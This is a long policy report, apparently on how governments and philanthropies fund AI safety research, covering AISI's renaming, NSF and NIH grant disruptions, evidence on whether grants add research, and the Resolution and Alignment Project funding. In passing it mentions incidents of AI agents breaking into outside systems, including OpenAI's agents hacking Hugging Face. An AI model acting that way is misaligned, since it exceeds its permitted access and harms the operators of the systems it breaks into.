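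The larger change to the institute's scope came in February 2025, seven months after the election. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help develop chemical and biological weapons, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The announcement came three days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, so the change of government in Washington may have influenced Kyle as much as the one in London.

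AISI continued to support alignment research under its new name, launching the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme, five months after the change. But a team studying whether recruitment software discriminates against older applicants could no longer expect much help from the institute and would have to look to UKRI, which still lists responsible and trustworthy AI as a priority.

### What unstable funding does to researchers

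The best evidence on interrupted funding comes from medical research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Wei Yang Tham and colleagues used linked university payroll, tax and census records to study laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. They compared staff in laboratories whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with staff in laboratories whose funding continued. An interruption made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent. Around half of the people affected appeared to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than staff in laboratories with continuous funding.

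AI researchers can usually find work in industry, so unemployment is probably a smaller risk for them. The greater risk may be that they leave universities and stop publishing, even if they continue to work on safety at a company.

NSF also stopped making awards three times in 2025, for a total of 50 working days, about a fifth of the working year, according to Grant Witness' *Pauses in NSF Grantmaking >5 Business Days since 1970* (2026). The longest pause lasted 38 working days and coincided with the autumn government shutdown. Not all of this was unusual, because NSF had also paused for 11 working days when the financial year changed in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

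At one university, successful NSF proposals now take an average of 395 days to become awards, more than twice the six months NSF aims for in answering applicants. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, by Agarwal, also describes a researcher whom NSF told to expect two grants in spring 2025. Neither arrived, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member and could no longer train the usual 10 to 12 undergraduate assistants. Agarwal works for an association of research universities that campaigns for more funding, so these may be some of the worst cases. She also reports one improvement, a record 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026.

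The same problem can occur even when an agency spends its full budget. NIH committed its entire budget in both 2025 and 2026, but it made fewer awards and made many of them late in the year. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) reports that institutions responded by cutting staff and graduate places. A university that admits doctoral students in spring can't count on a grant that may arrive in September. AI safety has few experienced supervisors, so a lost year of admissions could reduce the number of researchers long after the budget recovers.

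### Does a security label protect safety research?

Supporters of the security label can cite evidence from both countries. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept his institute, requested more money for it and started a programme on interpretability and control. Britain's renamed institute gained a larger grant programme and, in October 2026, a promise of more money. Politicians who disagree about regulation or free speech can usually agree that chatbots should not help terrorists.

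The opposing view is that using the label saved some safety research by abandoning the rest. For example, a tool that detects deepfakes can help counter both blackmail and false election stories. Researchers who describe the first purpose can present their work as security, but those who describe the second may lose funding for almost the same work. Projects on discrimination are harder to redescribe because their main purpose is to protect particular groups from unfair treatment. The label also favours research on threats from enemies and criminals over research on harm that a government might cause with its own AI.

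Both views fit the facts, since they are mostly about different topics. It is uncertain whether the programmes survived because of their new names. Advanced AI became much more capable over the same period, and incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems gave any government a reason to pay for research on control. The programmes were also cheap enough to be overlooked in most searches for savings. Neither country offers a strong test, because the governments that adopted the new names are the ones that have funded research under them. A better test will come when a different party inherits CAISI or the AI Security Institute.

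For now, the label seems a reasonable way to protect research on misuse and loss of control, as long as another funder covers the research it leaves out. UKRI does this in Britain. NSF used to do it in the United States, but it is the agency that cancelled the grants.

### Multi-year awards, independent bodies and pooled funds

Paying for a whole project at the start protects it from later budget cuts, but an agency that switches to this method on a fixed budget can make fewer new grants for the first few years. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and normally signs 100 new grants, each worth $1 million over four years and paid in yearly instalments. Each year it pays $250,000 to each of 400 grants. If it begins to pay for new grants in full, $75 million must still go to the older ones in the first year, and the other $25 million covers only 25 new grants. The number of new grants then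 rises by 25 a year and is back to 100 in the fourth year.

NSF has recently made a similar switch, which helps explain why it funds fewer projects. In 2025 it spent its full $8.2 billion, but the budgets of newly awarded projects totalled about $6 billion, over 25 per cent less than the year before (Grant Witness, *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, 2026). Once the change is complete, a smaller appropriation should do less damage to projects already under way. The change won't stop cancellations, because universities draw most of their money as they spend it, and the agency can end an award before all of it is drawn.

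An arm's-length body limits ministers' control over grants. Under the law that created ARIA, ministers cannot dissolve it in its first ten years and can give it directions only on national security. They still control its future budget. Formal independence can also prove weak. NSF has a governing board of outside experts, but the White House dismissed all its members in April 2026, and the seats were still empty in September. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, blames a change in 2012, when Congress stopped requiring the Senate to confirm the members. Senators who had voted on each appointment might have defended the board more strongly, though they might still have failed to save it.

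Legislators can also attach conditions to the money. The 5 per cent limit on cuts to NSF's directorates failed partly because it was in an accompanying report, which agencies usually follow but which generally lacks the force of law. A set-aside in the law itself would be harder to ignore. In its 2027 draft, the Senate criticises NSF for breaking the limit and would require it to publish funding opportunities on time. Such deadlines could especially help small fields, since a safety programme that never opens a call for proposals may have no grant holders to complain.

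Pooled funds spread the risk across several governments and donors, so a project can continue if one partner withdraws. They still depend on the host, as the doubts over a second round of the Alignment Project show. A pooled fund would be safer if it had its own legal identity and staff, and if partners paid their contributions at the start. Governments might find this hard to accept because they could not change their minds later.

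## Whether public grants add safety research or replace other money

Protecting a safety grant from politics is worthwhile only if the grant pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. Economists call this extra research "additionality". There seems to be no published measurement of it for any AI safety grant programme, so the best evidence comes from medicine and energy, where economists have compared funded researchers with similar people who were not funded.

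### What a £1 million grant adds

Suppose a government gives £1 million to a safety team that would otherwise have raised £600,000 from a charity. The team has £400,000 more than it would have had, but the total added to safety research also depends on what the charity does with the £600,000 it no longer needs to give. If the charity funds another safety project that had no funding, the grant has added the full £1 million, with £600,000 of it going to that other project.

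A grant of G adds G − D(1 − s) to safety research funding, where D is the other money it displaces and s is the share of D that goes to new safety work instead.

| What happens to the charity's £600,000 | Safety funding added |
|---|---|
| All of it goes to malaria nets | £400,000 |
| Half goes to a new safety project | £700,000 |
| All of it goes to a new safety project | £1,000,000 |
| As above, and the grant persuades another donor to move £200,000 into safety | £1,200,000 |

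The malaria case is an example of crowding out, in which public money causes other funders to give less to the field. The donor in the last row is an example of crowding in.

It can be hard to tell which funder is adding the research. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks under contracts in the United States and Europe, also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund to test AI agents. AI developers and charities set up that fund in 2023 with over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If the governments had not paid, the fund might have covered some of the same work, but it is too small to have replaced many public grants.

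Extra money also does not always produce extra research. If a team uses its grant to hire two people from another safety laboratory, that laboratory loses what the team gains. Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, cites the economist Paul Romer's complaint that governments subsidise research without asking whether universities will train enough people to do it.

### Researchers who just missed a grant

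NIH scores grant applications, and its institutes generally fund them in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the grant. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) and found that a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

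Jacob and Lefgren estimate that receiving an NIH grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper. They suggest that many of the researchers who missed out found money elsewhere. If so, the comparison was largely between two funded groups, and the one extra paper understates what $1.7 million can buy.

Counting only the lead researcher's papers can also miss much of the effect. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* compares publications in the years before and after NIH funding changed. If funding causes more research, output should rise only after funding increases. Ohio State News' *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects* reports that the largest increase came from studies not directly related to the grant, often without the lead researcher as a co-author. An evaluation of a safety grant should therefore track the work of the students and staff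 it paid for, as well as the professor's.

Measuring how much a grant programme adds to its field requires comparing whole fields of research. Even a perfect comparison of funded and rejected applicants would miss the programme's effects on other researchers. If a rejected applicant gets a charity's last £600,000, for example, someone else goes without it.

### Does public research draw in companies and charities?

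Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison for medicine in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They divided NIH funding into areas that combined a disease with a scientific approach, then looked for areas that had won more grants than expected by chance. Suppose two areas each have ten applications close to the funding cut-off. About five from each should win, but seven from one area and three from the other happen to succeed. The first area then gets two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is.

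A study of patents from 1980 to 2012 counted company patents in each research area, including those that did not cite NIH-funded work. If public grants had led companies to abandon their own research, the total would have fallen. Instead, an extra $10 million from NIH produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This is strong evidence that public medical research adds to private research overall.

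The finding that NIH funding led to additional patents is weaker evidence about the effects of AI safety grants. A drug company patents a treatment because it hopes to sell it, whereas an AI developer has less to gain from patenting a way to detect when its own chatbot lies. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had paid to study. Such spillovers are a benefit in medicine, but safety research that spreads to other uses may help make AI more capable.

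*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) examined funding for 3,460 science departments at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. When a department's federal funding rose by 1 per cent, its funding from companies rose by 0.47 per cent on average and its funding from non-profits by 0.41 per cent.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because most departments get far more money from the federal government than from any other source. For the life sciences at public universities, an extra $224,000 of federal money came with about $8,900 more from companies and $12,800 more from non-profits, or roughly 10 cents in total for each federal dollar.

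Lanahan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between federal funding and funding from other sources in mathematics and computer science as a whole. But among the departments that spent the most on research, a 1 per cent rise in federal funding came with a 1.2 per cent rise in funding from companies and a 1.1 per cent rise from non-profits. This is more than a one-for-one return, as Lanahan and colleagues describe it, only in percentage terms. If a department received $10 million from the federal government and $700,000 each from companies and non-profits, an extra $100,000 of federal funding would come with about $16,000 more from companies and non-profits combined.

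They do not claim that federal money caused the increases. A university that hires a brilliant professor, for example, may attract more money from all its funders at once.

Blume-Kohout and colleagues' *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimates that each federal dollar causes universities to receive another 33 cents from other sources. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities, perhaps because other funders treat a federal grant as a sign of quality. If so, a safety grant to a little-known laboratory may attract more outside money than the same grant to Stanford. But in later work on the years after 2003, when NIH's budget had stopped growing quickly, the same economists found that federal and other funding moved in opposite directions at research-intensive universities. The effect of grants on other funding may therefore depend on whether public budgets are growing.

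A funder can also try to bring in other money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports AI safety, began offering matching pledges in 2025. It adds a set amount, such as $1 or $3, for every dollar that a group raises from outside donors (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025)). A government could do the same, but a match adds less than it seems to if the donors would have given to another safety group anyway.

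### Moving scientists to a new subject

Expanding AI safety research through grants depends partly on whether they can persuade researchers from other fields to work on it. The best-known evidence comes from Harvard economist Kyle Myers's study of NIH calls for research on particular topics. In his 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

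Scientists' previous work influenced who applied much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to a funding call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

These figures would be discouraging if they applied directly to AI. The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants averaged less than $1 million each, spread over several years. Multiplying the Alignment Project's average grant by its success rate gives an expected value of only about £34,000 per application, which would be unlikely to persuade a biologist with an established laboratory to change subject.

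The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that the high switching costs of targeted calls may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue these grants are more productive. A call can therefore be good value even if most of the winners already worked on something similar.

Later studies disagree about how much targeted grants change what scientists study. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Researchers whose funder had set the theme changed their interests more than those who had proposed their own, but both groups tended to drift back toward their earlier interests when the funding ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway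 and Switzerland caused larger shifts than ordinary ones.

The most encouraging result comes from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won American energy grants with similar scientists who did not. After funding, the winners' publications moved closer to the subject of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a DARPA-style energy agency that explicitly tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for NSF's general calls.

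This suggests that a programme's design matters as much as its budget. NSF has left safety researchers to apply through its general computing calls, which is probably a poor way to bring in new people. AI Forge and ARIA are closer to the ARPA-E model, but AI Forge's projects last only a year. If AI researchers behave like the British scientists, some will return to their old subjects unless they get another grant.

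### Is a safety call just buying a new label?

Relabelling happens when researchers use the language of a new funding call to describe work they would have done anyway. Myers's results make this a reasonable worry, because the researchers most likely to apply are those whose existing work is closest to the topic.

A robotics team might win a £1 million safety grant for experiments that a general computing programme would otherwise have funded with the same amount. The computing programme would then probably spend its £1 million on something unrelated to safety, such as faster databases. In that case, D is £1 million and s is zero in the formula above, so the grant adds nothing to safety research. But if the general programme would have paid only £600,000, the safety grant still pays for £400,000 of additional work, even if the subject is not new.

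How much a public grant adds to safety research depends heavily on whose money it replaces. A charity that funds only AI safety will probably spend what it saves on another safety project, provided it can find a good one, but a general science council probably won't. Grants to people who already have safety donors may therefore add more to the field than grants to people with plenty of general funding, even though the second group looks more like new recruits.

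Comparing a researcher's publications before and after a grant can help detect relabelling. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of keywords two sets share divided by the number of distinct keywords across them. Suppose an engineer's old papers have the keywords "robotics", "control", "vision" and "planning". If the new papers replace "planning" with "safety", the sets share three of five keywords and score 0.6, so perhaps only the label has changed. If the new keywords are "language models", "deception", "interpretability" and "control", the sets share one of seven and score about 0.14, which suggests a real change of topic.

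A low score is not always better, because an expert on rare failures in cars may help most by continuing to study rare failures. An evaluator would have to read some of the papers to check whether the experiments now answer a safety question.

A targeted call for proposals may also influence applicants who don't win. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examines such calls from a Swedish research foundation. Applicants moved towards a call's topic more than similar scientists who had not applied, but winners and losers moved at about the same rate. Writing a proposal may have given the losers ideas and collaborators that they kept. The study could not fully rule out that scientists already moving towards a topic were more likely to apply.

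The Alignment Project may have done some good even through its roughly 740 rejected applications if writing a proposal turned applicants toward safety research. But if applicants were already moving toward it, the fund may have contributed little even to the winners' new publications. Comparing funded and rejected applicants would show no difference in either case, so an evaluator would also need a group that never applied.

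### How to evaluate a safety grant programme

No AI safety funder appears to have published an evaluation with a comparison group. The closest available evidence is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of training and fellowship schemes, which found that none of the 17 schemes had compared its participants with rejected applicants or anyone else. The schemes that considered what would have happened without them only asked their participants. Yet the schemes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could easily follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place.

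Before giving, some donors try to estimate what their money would add. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* considered three levels of donation for each of 18 public AI safety proposals open on 31 July 2026: nothing, part of the request and the full amount. Each forecast was about a specific result, such as an AI company or government institute documenting its use of a group's tools in an official model evaluation. The difference between the forecasts with and without a donation is an estimate of what the donation would add.

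FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* judged that a further grant would add much less because the same researchers had recently received large institutional funding. The forecast is plausible, but it still needs to be checked against what happened.

A proper evaluation would begin by comparing the Alignment Project's 60 winners with its 41 rejected finalists. AISI could ask both groups each year what they work on, who pays for it and how many people they employ. The question about funding is essential because, without it, a rejected team that did the same project with a charity's money would make the grant look useless.

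The numbers of winners and rejected finalists are small. If 60 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the rejected finalists were still working on alignment after three years, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Funders would need to pool their data to detect a smaller difference. By comparison, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, part of the same project as the Norwegian and Swiss study, draws on 100 targeted programmes and more than 10,000 grants.

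The way funders choose projects also makes the effect of grants hard to measure. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* warns that comparing proposals just above and below a funding cut-off does not suit many schemes, because staff can pass over a high-scoring proposal for one they prefer. At ARIA, where a programme director decides, there may be no meaningful cut-off. The EU funds proposals in order of score, which suits the method better, but its topic on assessing general-purpose AI had only two winners. A funder could draw lots among proposals that reviewers can't separate, such as those with almost identical scores. Any later difference between the winners and losers of the draw would then be due to the grant or to chance.

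Evaluators should count researchers who enter AI safety separately from those who only move between safety laboratories. Dugoua measures how US Energy Department funding affects the supply of researchers by counting doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020. Evaluators could do the same for AI safety, but a doctorate takes years, so they should also count researchers publishing their first safety paper and note where they worked before.

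Finally, evaluators should check whether researchers who change subject under a grant stay with the new subject after the grant ends. The British results suggest that a survey in the last month of a grant would overstate the lasting effect, and that a survey two or three years later would be more useful.

### What carries over to AI safety

The finding that calls mostly attract people who already do similar work probably applies to AI safety, because expertise takes time to acquire in every science. Researchers' tendency to drift back to their earlier work probably applies too, since it appeared in several fields. That tendency is a good reason to distrust short programmes with no successor.

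Myers's figure of $1 million a year probably doesn't apply to AI safety. A medical researcher may need new equipment, animals and approvals to change subject, while a machine-learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of their existing code. Newcomers to AI safety also have less existing literature to learn. But AI companies offer salaries that few universities can match, so a grant large enough to change a professor's topic may not keep a talented student at the university.

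The evidence on whether public grants attract other money ("crowding in") applies least well to AI safety. The federal government provided about three-quarters of American university funding in mathematics and computer science from 2010 to 2014, whereas charities and companies play a much larger part in AI safety. AI safety has only a few large funders, and they often know one another's plans, so a public grant may quickly lead a charity to withdraw. Knowing those plans also makes it easier for the charity to find another safety project to fund, so its withdrawal may barely reduce total safety funding.

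Timing also affects whether a grant counts as adding research. If a grant produces a method in 2027 that a company would have developed by 2029, a study with a ten-year horizon would find no lasting effect. But AI models improve every few months, so the method could matter most during those two years. Evaluators should record when results appear and when developers or governments begin to use them, as well as whether someone else would eventually have done the work.

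## How public and philanthropic money differ in what they fund

Governments are joining a field where one charitable funder already spends heavily. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, is less than 4 per cent of that. A government therefore needs to know what its money can do that a charity's can't.

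### One grant of $160 million and 60 smaller ones

In summer 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a non-profit that had launched that June as Sequent. Researchers from Timaeus, a start-up that works on alignment theory, joined its founders from AISI (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). They want good reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains it, and plan to use AI for much of the research.

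Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, joined AISI in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he would leave "soon" for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area, but would continue to advise the institute. Resolution's launch post in June 2026 still gave his AISI title, while a later podcast interview by Reed describes him as the institute's former chief scientist, so he probably left in the middle of the year. His stated reason suggests that he did not leave government for a bigger budget.

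| | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million (about $36 million) from governments, charities and companies | $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Recipients | 60 projects, normally £50,000 to £1 million each | One non-profit |
| Length | Usually six to 24 months | No end date announced |
| Way in | Open call with over 800 applications | Direct conversation with the funder |
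| Planned or actual time to a decision | 16 weeks from opening, ten from the deadline | Six weeks from the first conversation |

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. If it averaged 60 over four years, its full $160 million grant would provide about $670,000 per person a year for all expenses, including salaries and computing. The Alignment Project is funding five researchers at the ELLIS Institute for two years. If their project received £1 million, the normal maximum, it would have £100,000 (about $133,000) per researcher a year, plus any computing credits. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above the norm for universities and non-profits, but without the valuable shares that leading AI companies offer.

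Governments can also pay for people and computing on this scale. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff and has its own computing budget. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million (more than US$200 million), which exceeds the Resolution grant. But more than six months passed between Canada's letter of intent and its announcement of the money, whereas Coefficient Giving took six weeks. The Resolution case is therefore good evidence that a charity can move faster, but not that only a charity can afford a large laboratory.

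The case also shows how much good work a small public fund can leave unfunded. After reviewing the Alignment Project's applications, Irving wrote on social media that about 100 were "very promising" and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. New partners then brought in £12 million. The grant to Resolution would have covered a £17 million shortfall about seven times over.

It is too early to know whether one large team will achieve more than dozens of small ones. Resolution argues that researchers with different approaches should work side by side, because separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would have few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. Everyone in one organisation could share the same blind spots, a risk Resolution hopes to avoid by giving its research directors considerable freedom over what they study and whom they hire.

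### Speed and who can apply

Charities have a much smaller advantage in speed when they run open calls. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, began with a 300-word application, and the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. AISI allowed 1,200 words in its first form and planned to answer about a week after the deadline. Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed applications as they arrived, which gave its applicants one advantage.

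Charities make direct grants exceptionally fast. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Fewer checks save time but leave fewer people to notice a mistake. They also favour applicants whom the funder already knows or is eager to meet. An unknown lecturer with an equally good idea would probably have to wait to speak to the funder.

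Charities can also be more flexible about who can apply. In the Alignment Project, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation, so most doctoral students could join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply, though AISI might have to find an organisation to manage their grant. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, was open to individuals and organisations anywhere.

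Coefficient Giving set few rules about applicants, but the same call excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of biased recruitment software would therefore have been ineligible, although it would suit many public programmes on trustworthy AI.

### Do flexible grants produce bolder research?

Some speculative early grants from charities have succeeded. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by students associated with a Stanford research group. The project grew into MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) presents this as an example of a grantee that did not look important at first. However, one hand-picked success is weak evidence, and the Alignment Project has also backed unusual ideas, such as its particle physics project.

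Better evidence comes from medicine, where *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, with others who relied mainly on NIH grants. Howard Hughes chose people instead of projects. It typically appointed them for five years and was lenient at the first review. If it ended an appointment, it funded the scientist for two more years to allow time to find other support. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and the money stopped if the agency refused to renew them.

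The study covered 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes had appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Since Howard Hughes had not chosen its scientists at random, the economists used past papers, funding and other characteristics to estimate the probability, p, that each scientist would be appointed. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. To make the remaining prize winners more like the Howard Hughes scientists, their preferred analysis weighted each winner in proportion to p/(1 − p), so that someone with a 50 per cent chance of an appointment counted nine times as much as someone with a 10 per cent chance. They compared the changes in the two groups' output after the appointments, which removed the effect of any constant difference in talent.

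A Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. Howard Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more "flops", papers that attracted less attention than any of their earlier work, and moved further from their previous subjects. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks, and not simply that Howard Hughes had picked the best people. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments.

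The blog Nintil questions whether weighting could make the groups comparable. Before their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the prize winners. This objection is serious, but it is less damaging because the weighted groups' output had followed similar paths before the appointments. Nintil also notes that three-year NIH grants, which the study treats as typical, have become rare.

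Azoulay and colleagues recognise other limits. The Howard Hughes scientists published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants. The approach may also work less well for scientists who are not exceptional, and a larger programme might struggle to give everyone such detailed feedback from leading experts.

For AI safety, the study's most important limit is that it tests the terms of a grant, not who pays for it. A government can offer similar terms, as NIH does on a small scale through its Director's Pioneer Award, which supports scientists for five years. Some large charitable grants in AI safety are shorter. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Howard Hughes scientists needed longer than either grant lasts to pull ahead. If superintelligence arrives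 within a few years, as Resolution's founders believe it could, research that produces results only after five years may come too late.

The study still supports giving researchers room to fail and to change direction. The Alignment Project gives them less room, because it ties payments to milestones and ends the funding agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university.

### Paperwork and openness

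Public grants generally come with more paperwork. The AI Security Institute requires a final report and an audit trail for staff time, and it typically expects monthly calls between a team and its adviser. It can end the funding or ask for some of the money back if a team doesn't finish. Researchers own what they invent but must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, normally claims no rights to inventions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals. But Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time, and each further payment depends partly on an annual report.

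Charities can choose how much to reveal. In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy promised to publish almost all of its grants, with exceptions for reasons that included safety. EA Funds, which runs several smaller charitable funds, used to publish its managers' reasons for making grants. Those reports took too long to write, so it replaced them with a database of recipients and amounts. Outsiders can use the database to see where the money went, but not to judge whether the decisions were sensible.

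AI safety's largest charitable funder is fairly open by the standards of philanthropy, since many foundations publish less about their grants. Publish What You Fund's *Philanthropic foundations falling short on local funding transparency* (2025) examined foundations that had endorsed a statement on international development and found that only eight kept public, up-to-date grant data. Inside Philanthropy adds that even a good database may be incomplete if a donor gives through a private company or a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities.

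The public has stronger rights to information about a grant when a government pays for it. Anyone can use Britain's freedom of information law to ask AISI for documents about a grant, and MPs can question the minister responsible. The law has exceptions, and Parliament exempted ARIA from it altogether. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving has a similar right to see why it chose Resolution.

### Access to company models and secret information

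Governments have a clear advantage in access. AISI's staff have "priority access to top models", according to the UK government, and can work with intelligence agencies that would not share secrets with a charity. Irving recalls that within days of joining he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

Mainly government employees have this access. The Alignment Project offers its researchers computing, credits for using AI models and advice from AISI's experts, but the benefits it lists publicly don't include secret information or unreleased models. A university team with a public grant may therefore have no better access than one with a charitable grant.

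Money can buy some of the security an organisation needs to get access to AI companies' best models. Resolution expects companies to keep some of these models from the public for long periods and to share them only with organisations that protect them well. If adequate security costs $3 million a year, that is $50,000 per person for an organisation of 60, but $500,000 per person for a team of six. Even with that security in place, a company may be unable to share a model if someone else, such as a government, also has a say in who can use it.

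Charity-funded researchers can still gain access when a company cooperates. For example, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But these researchers usually need the company's agreement, while a regulator such as the EU's AI Office can demand access.

### Legitimacy, universities and staying power

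A strong argument for public money is that AI could harm people who have no say in how a foundation spends its money. Voters can at least remove a government whose priorities they dislike. But supporters of philanthropy can point out that voters have almost no influence over individual grants, and that few have heard of the Alignment Project. Democratic legitimacy therefore matters more for deciding which risks deserve attention than for choosing between two research proposals.

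Public funders also help to maintain the universities where new researchers train, and charities often pay less of that cost. In the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10 per cent, so a $1 million award can include at most $100,000 for buildings, administration and other shared costs. A university that normally adds 50 per cent to direct costs would charge $450,000 on the remaining $900,000, and would have to find the other $350,000 elsewhere. Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that hiring experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for beginners.

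Public grants don't always pay for training. The Alignment Project can pay doctoral students for their work on a project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. NSF's longer grants are better suited to funding a whole degree.

How long funding lasts seems to depend more on a funder's commitments than on whether the funder is public or private. Two government programmes, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project, stopped inviting applications within two rounds. Coefficient Giving, a charity, stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced that it was closing the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than it had planned. Howard Hughes, also a charity, has been steadier than the two government programmes and has supported some scientists for more than 15 years.

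### Freedom from politics and dependence on donors

Philanthropy can protect research from elections, as its supporters argue, but only if donors already care about the topic. When NSF cancelled grants on misinformation, for example, a foundation was free to keep funding the same work. A foundation may have no interest in the subject, however, and the largest AI safety funder concentrates on catastrophic risks.

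Dependence on a few donors creates its own risks. Much of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so if it did not renew its grant, Resolution would have to replace its entire income. The 60 Alignment Project teams also depend on a single programme, but many work at universities with other sources of money.

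Donors can influence governments as well as researchers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $580 million to AI safety, including $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit. OpenAI is now one of the companies that the field studies for the risks they pose. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, celebrated his grantees' influence on the policy response to ChatGPT and similar systems, and wrote that without the grantees policymakers would have been "slower to act". People who disagree with the donors' view of AI see this as unelected influence over public policy.

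A good reply is that politicians could ignore the advice and that donors paid to train experts when few governments were interested, though this was more persuasive when the field was tiny. A funder that commits $1 billion a year can affect which subjects researchers choose and which jobs exist, even if it never tells anyone what to conclude.

More donors would reduce this dependence. Resolution expresses hope for a great deal of new charitable money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. But much of that wealth would come from the companies whose systems the researchers are meant to examine. Public money would then have the further advantage of not depending on one company's success, although governments also want their AI industries to grow.

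### Joint calls and who sets the agenda

Public and private funders can combine their strengths by paying for the same call. Charities contributed to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project, two calls run by public agencies. In June 2026 ARIA, a public funder, joined a call managed by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the Cooperative AI Foundation as another partner, with support from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Together they offered up to $10 million.

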